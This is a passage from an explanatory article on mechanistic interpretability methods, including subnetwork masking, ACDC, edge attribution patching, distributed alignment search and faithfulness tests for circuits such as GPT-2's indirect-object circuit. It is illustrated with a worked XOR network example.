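Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of subnetworks. Let q be the probability that any one subnetwork of a random network does the task well, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them does is roughly (1 − q)^S. Even if q is tiny, S grows so fast with the width of the network that this chance approaches zero. Choosing a mask is therefore a way of training the network, so a high score for a masked subnetwork does not by itself show that the original network had learned anything.

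Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks are already trained, so these probably contain fewer subnetworks that work in a radically different way. They also choose their targets from the task the network learned, so the easiest way to get a good score is to select weights that already perform the target function. This choice would exclude a target like "x1 but not x2", which isn't part of what the XOR network does.

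To support this reply, Csordás and colleagues applied each mask to only about half of the network, either the layers near the input or those near the output, and left the other half intact. If the mask had assembled a new way of getting the answer, the intact half should have worked poorly with activations from the masked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network on double addition with its early layers masked. They suspect that this network combined several redundant pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half. A smaller version behaved like the other networks.

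As a different control, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on two versions of BERT with weights reset to random values, and compared the results with those from the trained BERT. In one version, they reset only the encoder (all the layers above the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers BERT starts from for each word). In the other, they also reset the embeddings. The best subnetworks scored as follows.

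| Task | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Sentence structure (dependency parsing) | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

On parts of speech, the trained encoder scores 93.4 and a randomly weighted one scores 87.5. The gap is small because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embeddings are enough for most of the task. In dependency parsing, the gap is more than 30 points, which is good evidence that training put something in the encoder for the search to find. Cao and colleagues say in their abstract that subnetworks do better than an extra network on the trained model and worse on random ones. But on parts of speech, the extra network scored slightly lower than the subnetwork on both random versions.

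They also varied how many switches the search could set. BERT has 72 matrices of 768 × 768 weights, so giving each weight its own switch takes about 42 million switches. Having only one switch per matrix, or 72 in all, makes it much harder to build a new function, but the search still scored well on parts of speech and dependency parsing.

Even with the random-network control, a search might be able to build things from trained weights that it couldn't build from random ones. The half-masked experiment is more direct because it tests whether the selected part still works with the network it came from. I would trust a learned mask most when it has passed both tests and the target is something the full network has been shown to do.

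### Testing one connection at a time

The second family of methods changes the model's own activations and observes how its behaviour changes. To test the connection from a component u to a later component v, a researcher gives v the output that u produces on an altered input. Every other component still receives u's original output, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from that one connection.

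*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which runs these experiments in a fixed order:

1. Draw the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the flows of information between them as connections. Choose a set of inputs, an altered version of each, and a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the layers.
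3. At each node, take one incoming connection, replace what it carries with its value on the altered input, and run the model.
4. If this moves the output further from the full model's by less than τ, leave the replacement in place for good. Otherwise restore the connection.
5. Once every connection has had its turn, return the ones that are left.

ACDC most often calculates the distance in step 4 with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Researchers can also use a measure made for the task, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".

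In the XOR network, let the input be (1, 0), where the output is 1, and let the altered input be (1, 1), where h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. The distance is the difference from 1, and τ is 0.5. Replacing the value h1 sends to the output with its value on the altered input changes the result to 2, and doing the same for h2 changes it to −1, so ACDC keeps both connections. It also keeps both connections from x2, but deletes those from x1 because they carry the same value on both inputs. The resulting circuit leaves out x1, although XOR depends on both inputs. The circuit explains why the network responds differently to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a different altered input would have produced a different circuit.

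The result also depends on the threshold and the order in which ACDC tests connections. With τ at 1.5, replacing what h1 sends to the output changes the result by only 1, so ACDC removes that connection, and the output is now 2. Replacing what h2 sends then brings the output down to 0, which is no further from the correct value of 1 than before, so ACDC removes that connection too, and nothing is left. If ACDC had tested h2 first, the replacement would have moved the output by 2, more than the threshold, and ACDC would have kept the connection.

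The original ACDC paper reports that ACDC and subnetwork probing recover most of a circuit that people had already worked out by hand, and that ACDC fully recovers the circuits of some toy models when it uses zeros as replacements. It also describes a first outline of a circuit for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2, which could not be checked against an earlier answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* goes further, crediting ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits without human intervention, including the one GPT-2 uses to choose between "Mary" and "John". But a person still has to choose the behaviour, the inputs, the alterations and the threshold.

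### Replacing the experiments with a gradient

ACDC is slow because each test requires running the model again. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and each head has three separate inputs, which makes 32,491 possible connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the results of all these tests at once. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, gives the connection from u to v the score

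(a′ − a) · g,

where a is u's activation on the original input, a′ is its activation on the altered input, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to v's input, computed on the original input. The score is the change in what the connection carries, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to a small change there. One run on each input supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. The researcher then deletes the connections with the smallest scores.

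Syed and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with circuits that people had found by hand. Averaged over all their tasks, EAP was better than the other methods, including ACDC, at ranking the connections in those circuits above the rest. EAP only estimates the effects that ACDC measures, but it may do better because it scores every connection in the intact model, whereas ACDC's tests depend on what it has already deleted, as in the XOR network.

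The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly to the change. In the XOR network, the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1) starts at a corner. At (1, 0), the input to h2 is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, where a ReLU switches from flat to rising. The slope there is a matter of convention, and software usually takes it to be 0.

| Connection | Change carried | Gradient at (1, 0) | EAP score | True effect | Score with averaged gradient |
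|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 to h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 to output | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

EAP gives the connection from x2 to h2 a score of 0, so that connection would be among the first removed, even though its true effect is −2, the largest in the network. The connection from h2 to the output gets the right score because the output is a plain sum, so its slope is the same everywhere. EAP would also score the connection from x2 to h2 correctly if we started at (1, 1) and went to (1, 0), because h2 is active at (1, 1) and its slope there is 1.

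Averaging the gradient along the whole path between the two inputs, instead of taking it only at the start, corrects this error. Between (1, 0) and (1, 1), the total going into h2 rises from 0 to 1, and the slope of the ReLU is 1 at every point after the first. The average gradient is therefore 1 × −2 = −2, and multiplying it by the change of 1 gives −2, the true effect. This version is called EAP-IG because it uses integrated gradients. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes it to Hanna and colleagues, who wanted more faithful circuits. In practice, the program computes the gradient at several points between the two inputs, so it needs several backward passes instead of one.

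Averaging gradients does not always recover the effect of a patch. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, p and q, which both go from 0 to 1. Patching p alone leaves the output at 0, because q is still 0. But the gradient with respect to p equals q, which averages 0.5 along the way, so EAP-IG gives p a score of 0.5. EAP-IG divides the change that p and q produce together between them, while a patch measures the effect of changing p alone. The two methods agree on the XOR network only because h1 and h2 affect the output separately.

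Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines the two families. It puts a switch m on each connection and passes on m · a + (1 − m) · a′, where a is the value from the original input and a′ the value from the altered one. A connection that is switched off therefore carries a′ rather than zero. Gradient descent adjusts all the switches together, with a penalty on the number left on. This takes into account connections that matter only in combination, which ACDC can miss because it tests one at a time. It also brings back the worry that the search might create a function instead of finding one already in the model. Using far fewer switches than one per weight partly guards against this, as does training them to match the full model's output, even when that output is wrong.

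Attribution methods are still in use and still changing. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a November 2025 survey, covers attribution patching, EAP and EAP-IG. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, from July 2026, presents ACDC as its example of automated discovery. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching and cites a 2025 alternative, relevance patching (RelP). A second-order term accounts for how fast the gradient is changing. It would not fix the XOR example, because a ReLU is straight on both sides of its corner, but it could help in GPT-2, which uses a smoothly curved function instead.

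### Why not search for the best circuit exactly?

There are far too many subnetworks to try them all, but an algorithm might still find the best circuit without doing so. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether such an algorithm could exist for multi-layer perceptrons, counting each neuron as a separate part.

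Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a large family of famous problems. Nobody has found efficient algorithms for those problems, and most experts believe that none exist. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked efficiently. The class Σp2 contains problems that are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution may be infeasible.

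| What to find | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| At most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons whose patching produces a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
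| A sufficient circuit of any size, plus one neuron it cannot lose | Efficient | Unknown |

The first row shows why generalising from a test set is risky. Anyone can check a circuit on known inputs by running it, but there is no such quick check for a claim about all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this is partly why some circuits look faithful on the researcher's examples but fail on others.

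Most of the hard problems stay hard when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms for several kinds of approximation, including some that allow occasional wrong answers, so settling for a circuit close to the smallest possible size doesn't help either.

The problem in the last row is easier because it requires much less of the circuit. Suppose neurons are deleted in a fixed order until none is left. The full network reproduces its own output, and we assume the empty one does not, so some deletion must break the behaviour. The circuit just before that deletion is sufficient, and it can't lose the next neuron in the order. A program could find such a deletion among 350,208 neurons in about 19 runs by repeatedly halving the interval in which the break must lie. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal. It may still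 contain any number of neurons that do nothing.

Testing every neuron in this way would not ensure that the circuit is minimal either. On the input (1, 1), deleting either hidden unit of the XOR network makes the output wrong, so each seems necessary, but deleting both restores the correct output of 0. To be sure that no smaller set of neurons would work, one has to consider every combination of deletions.

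Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to solve the problem of finding a minimal circuit but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They suggest that this is why its circuits can be useful and still contain superfluous parts, and why its performance varies so much between tasks and settings.

These worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm is likely to work for every network, but trained networks might have some regularity that makes them easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the NP-complete problems can be translated into satisfiability, a standard problem in logic that existing programs often handle well in practice. They leave open how hard the problem is for minimal circuits of unlimited size.

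The definitions in Adolfi and colleagues' paper also require a circuit to give exactly the same output as the network, whereas ACDC and EAP accept a circuit that comes close. The paper leaves open, for future work, whether allowing some error in the output would make the search easier.

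## How is the role of an isolated part worked out?

A program such as ACDC returns a list of components and connections, but not the algorithm they run. In the list for GPT-2's choice between "Mary" and "John", one attention head might copy a name to the output while another affects which name the first one copies. Ablating either head would lower the score for "Mary", even though they do different jobs.

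Researchers can work out a part's role from the bottom up, by studying each head and piecing the algorithm together. They can also guess the algorithm first and then look for its variables inside the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

### A circuit for choosing between two names

The classic bottom-up study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object of "gave".

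Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured the logit difference, GPT-2's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 scored the correct name higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

A simple algorithm for the task is to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together do roughly this, and they sorted those heads into seven classes. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

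| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
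| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head "attends" to that token. The head then adds up the tokens' values, weighted by attention, and writes the result to the current token's residual stream.

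In the example sentence, the previous token heads act at "went", where they record that the word before it was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads also act at the second "John", but they attend to "went", because the previous token heads marked it as the word after "John".

The rest happens at "to", the last word. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass information from it to the queries of the name movers. This lowers the name movers' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score. The negative name movers lower that score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

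### The evidence for each role

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. To test whether head A affects head B directly, they did the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every activation.
2. Run the original sentence again with all heads frozen at their original activations, except A, which gets its activation from the altered sentence. Let the MLP blocks recompute.
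3. Save the input that B would now receive.
4. Run the original sentence once more, overwriting only that input to B, and see how far the logit difference falls.

Freezing the other heads matters because A could also affect B through a third head, and this method excludes such indirect effects.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Their attention to the correct name averages 0.59 out of 1, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The calculation uses the head's own weights and doesn't require an IOI sentence, so it supports the claim that these heads copy names in general.

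For the S-inhibition heads, the evidence goes into more detail about the signal they send. Patching the paths from these heads to the name movers' queries increased attention to the first "John". But the heads could be sending a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the name in that place"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues altered the sentences and patched in only the S-inhibition heads' output. Replacing all the names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant, while swapping the first two names inverts the position signal. The logit differences were:

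| Token signal | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These numbers roughly fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for an original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

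The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their output from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score of B after "A B … A". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do this on strings of random tokens. In the IOI sentence, this would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help choose a name. The circuit instead uses the heads' output to locate the first "John". Someone who had studied these heads only on repeated sequences would have correctly described what they do there but missed their role in this task.

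Other parts of the account are less well supported. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode a position or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They say they ran out of time to check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads fit their supposed role. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks. Ablating all of these except the first made the model prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of about −1.1, so at least some of them do something that the three-step algorithm doesn't include.

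If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as the account holds, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

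The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to compare sentences GPT-2 gets right with those it gets wrong. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery, which Wang's team made at Redwood Research. Published accounts of the circuit have presumably reached the training data of newer models, so the task is a poor test of whether an AI system can discover a circuit on its own.

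### Does a network split a task into the obvious pieces?

Wang and colleagues needed a separate set of experiments to establish the role of each class of heads. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a single procedure for many networks, but asked a simpler question. They trained networks on tasks that combine two rules and tested whether each rule had its own subnetwork.

In one task, the network is given four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the fourth breaks at least one of these rules. A network could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "contact" and combine their results, or it could learn a single template for the combination. Other tasks pair these rules with a rule about the number of shapes, or test whether two words in a sentence are both singular or both plural.

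Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and learned a mask that selects a subnetwork able to pick the odd one out by the "inside" rule alone. They tested this subnetwork on images that break only that rule and on images that break only the "contact" rule. Then they deleted the subnetwork and ran both tests on the rest of the network. If the network is modular, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the rest of the network better on "contact". If the network has learned only a template, neither part should perform differently on the two tests.

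The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and a small BERT with four layers, in 16 combinations of network, task and rule. The isolated subnetwork showed a statistically significant difference between the two tests, by the usual 5 per cent standard, in all 16 combinations. The network that remained after ablation showed one in only 8.

The 16 out of 16 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because masks could also find a subnetwork for one rule and not the other in networks with random weights. Ablation better distinguished trained networks from random ones. Deleting the subnetwork from a random ResNet50 reduced performance on both tests to chance, and in a random BERT it often produced the opposite of the expected pattern. But three of the six results for the trained ResNet50 did not differ significantly from those for random networks.

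The procedure also favoured finding modularity, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings for each network and rule that gave the clearest ablation pattern on validation data. Half of the ablation tests still came out negative, which suggests that many networks split only part of the task. In ResNet50 models trained on number and contact, for example, the contact rule seemed to have a compact subnetwork, while the number rule was more spread out. Pretraining made BERT more reliably modular but had no clear effect on the image networks.

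When the tests succeed, they show that the network handles the two rules separately, but not how it applies either one. In the agreement tasks, the noun that matters is always the second word, so a subnetwork that seems to identify the subject might only check whether the second word is plural. Lepori and colleagues accept this limitation because they make claims only about how the rules are organised in the weights.

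### Swapping values between two runs

To test a whole algorithm, we need to check the values that its steps pass to one another. An interchange intervention does this with two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the network on b but gives one component the activation it had on s. This is activation patching, except that the researcher also has an algorithm that predicts the result. Running the algorithm on b, with the corresponding variable set to its value on s, gives the prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy is then

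IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) on which network and algorithm agree) / (number of pairs tested).

Take the XOR network again, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and count any output above one half as a yes. Here are two algorithms for XOR:

- Compute V1 = "x1 or x2" and V2 = "x1 and x2", and say yes if V1 is true and V2 is false.
- Store V = x1, and say yes if V differs from x2.

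Both algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs, so we can't tell from ordinary testing which one the network uses. Suppose h2 holds V2 in the first algorithm or V in the second. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, h1 stays at 1, h2 becomes 1, and the network outputs −1, which means no. The first algorithm also outputs no, because V2 is now true. The second outputs yes, because V is 1 and x2 is 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the first algorithm matches the network 16 times and the second only 9, so the IIA is 100 per cent for the first and 56 per cent for the second.

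But the score is perfect only if we read the output as a yes or a no. If we require the exact number, the first algorithm agrees with the network on only 10 pairs. For example, with (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the network returns 2 and the algorithm predicts 1. The unit h1 counts the ones in the input, and the yes-or-no test can't distinguish this from computing "or".

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses IIA to measure how closely a network approximates this, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats IIA as a measure of faithfulness. IIA is a more demanding test than comparing ordinary outputs.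 In an example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a network is right on all four of its inputs, but its IIA is only 81.25 per cent.

That paper claims that the method determines how a network actually produces its behaviour, not just how it might. The claim depends on how researchers match variables to activations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention without our knowing where the network represents each variable. To know where, we need an alignment, which in its strictest version assigns each variable its own block of neurons and leaves the rest unused.

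### Finding a variable that spans many neurons

A network may store several variables across the same neurons. Suppose a variable is the sum of two neurons' activations, and their difference carries something else. If the activations are (3, 1) on the base and (2, 6) on the source, swapping either neuron alone changes both the sum and the difference. To change only the variable, we have to combine the source's sum, 8, with the base's difference, 2. The new activations are (5, 3), and neither neuron had its new value in either run.

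*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such combinations, called distributed alignment search or DAS. It works like this:

1. Multiply the layer's activations h by a rotation matrix Q, giving new coordinates z = Qh.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of z with their values on the source input.
3. Rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
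4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, keeping the network's own weights frozen.
5. After many such adjustments, measure IIA on pairs that were not part of the training.

The researcher has to choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training with different values and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, replaced this trial and error with a learned mask over the coordinates.

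The original DAS paper found perfect alignments for two variables, whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". The equality variable did not break down into smaller representations, but the entailment variable consisted of smaller representations of the individual words. So a perfect alignment for entailment did not rule out that the network was only storing which words it had seen.

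### Did the swap use the network's own pathway?

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted output, which might not be one the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

The problem can arise in a layer with only two activations, c and d. In this example, c is 1 when the input has some feature and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network depends on c. The output does depend on d, but d is 0 on every input. The network therefore doesn't use the feature. Swapping c alone has no effect, and neither does swapping d alone, since that replaces 0 with 0.

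Now consider what happens if we take the sum c + d from the source and keep the difference c − d from the base, as DAS could easily learn to do. When (c, d) is (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source, the result is (0, 1). The swap has used information from c, which the network ignores, to change d, which was dormant until now, so the output changes as if we had switched on the feature.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers good explanations. They also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how that team trained and evaluated its alignments. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe part of the reply geometrically, saying that a faithful representation can lie partly in directions that later layers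 ignore.

Suppose, for example, that an earlier layer writes the feature to both activations, which are (1, 1) with the feature and (−1, −1) without it. Later layers read only d. It would be natural to say that the feature lies along c + d. The c component of that direction has no effect on the output, but this doesn't make the explanation false.

Wu and colleagues seem right that an unused component is not enough to show that an explanation is an illusion. The deciding factor in these examples is whether d carries the feature on ordinary inputs. In the dormant case, d is always 0, which a researcher could discover by recording activations without intervening. Makelov and colleagues also say that swapping subspaces can still be useful for interpretability, and they investigate what further evidence would show that a subspace is faithful.

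### Could any algorithm pass?

DAS with a rotation will miss variables that a network stores in a way too complicated for a rotation to recover. More flexible maps could find them, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map only has to be reversible, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

The proof also assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with text, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues think that real networks come close enough to meeting these conditions.

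The result is less surprising if we think of the map as a lookup table. The activations are different for every input, so they contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would do. For each output the algorithm predicts, there is also some activation that makes the network produce it. A flexible enough map can match each input's activations to one that produces the predicted output, whatever the network normally does with that information.

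This proves that such a map exists, but not that one can be learned from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one for the IOI task, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible map, it reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The proof assumes a network that can do the task, so it does not cover this result.

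Sutter and colleagues failed to match every algorithm in practice. In a task about whether pairs of objects were equal, an algorithm that stored the whole first object stayed at around 50 per cent IIA, even with a flexible map. They suspect that their map was too small. The IOI result still shows that a high IIA can come from the map instead of the network.

One restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, as we would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned. But this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues point to other remedies from the older debate about probes, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or reporting its complexity along with its accuracy.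 They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues used rotations followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, and tried to match Pythia to a rule that no competent model of English follows: use a singular verb if the subject is a man and a plural verb if the subject is a woman. They succeeded because the map combined one direction that separates the sentences by gender with another that changes the number of the verb. Unlike in the dormant case, the model may use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can produce such "parasite features" under fairly general conditions, and rotations under stricter ones.

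A more plausible example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, taking that variable's value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, and putting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked.

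Sutter and colleagues then examined the two coordinates by moving inputs around in them and recording how the answers changed. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, singular sentences were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences were in the region that produces plural verbs. In the addition case, sums with and without a carry were both in a region where the answer did not change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by ten.

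Ablating both coordinates reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1 to only 98.8 per cent, while ablating random pairs left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model can therefore add almost as well without the supposed carry variable, though Sutter and colleagues caution that other components might have compensated.

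## What shows that the network uses the isolated part?

A whole circuit can mislead us in the same way as Llama's supposed carry variable. It may give the right answer in isolation even though the full model relies on other parts, or on the circuit together with parts the researcher left out.

Wang and colleagues required their GPT-2 circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. Later researchers have developed statistical tests, a benchmark and proofs based on similar ideas. A circuit can meet one requirement and fail another, and its scores depend on how the experimenter runs the test.

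### Three requirements, and a circuit that fails one

Let F(X) be the average task score, such as the logit difference, when the components in X run normally and the experimenter ablates everything else. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and X \ K is X without the components in K.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M). Researchers often report the ratio F(C) / F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of C, F(C \ K) is close to F(M \ K). In other words, the same damage affects the circuit and the model in the same way.
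- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other members of C for which F(C \ K) and F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) clearly differ.

A toy model with a backup component illustrates the role of K. Suppose the input carries a signal s, which is 4 on the sentences of interest and 0 on altered ones. Component A passes the signal on, so A = s. Component B supplies whatever part of the signal A does not, so B = ReLU(s − A). Component Z always returns 0, and the model's output is A + B + Z. Ablating a component sets its output to 0, which is its value on the altered sentences.

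| Circuit | Output alone | Circuit without A | Full model without A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | Faithful but not complete |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 | Passes all three |
| A, B and Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | Faithful and complete but not minimal |

All three circuits have a perfect faithfulness score. Only the completeness test shows that the first one lacks the backup.

The backup also explains why minimality needs K. If we remove B while A is working, nothing changes, so B looks unnecessary. Removing B makes a difference only if we remove A first. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them.

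Even the completeness test can miss components, because it damages only those in the circuit. If the model also had one component that always added 1 and another that always subtracted 1, a circuit that left out both would still pass.

### How far can the experimenter move the score?

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any ablation test:

1. how finely to divide the model;
2. whether to cut nodes, connections or whole paths;
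3. what value to put in the gap;
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
5. whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one;
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

Their main example is the circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". In the original test, Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and distinguished between token positions. The circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

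Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Cutting connections instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Scores fell when they replaced the averages with activations from a single altered sentence, though for connections the drop was not statistically significant. Scores also fell when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2's does, and others gave scores below zero, meaning it favours the wrong name.

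Cutting connections at specific positions fits the published hypothesis best, since that hypothesis specifies which heads affect which others and at which positions. But the median score under this test was well over 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues think that Wang's team would have had much less confidence in the circuit, and might have included different connections, if they had seen such results.

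Even the order of averaging affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100 per cent. But the ratios for the individual sentences are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, and averaging the ratios instead gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

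An average can also hide large errors in both directions. On a few sentences, the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's own difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single sentences. They recommend reporting the worst case as well.

Faithfulness scores far above 100 per cent usually mean that the circuit is missing something. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that initially mislead the reader, reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 per cent. According to the paper, the circuit probably lacks many of the features that push the other way. Another circuit scored only 0.07, which suggests that it needs many more features of any kind.

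Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is correct everywhere, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program and not from training, so its algorithm is known. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which removes the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

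In GPT-2, zero ablation likewise tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model expect a name at all, while mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between two names, so a score from one test can't be used in place of a score from the other.

### Testing what each part is supposed to represent

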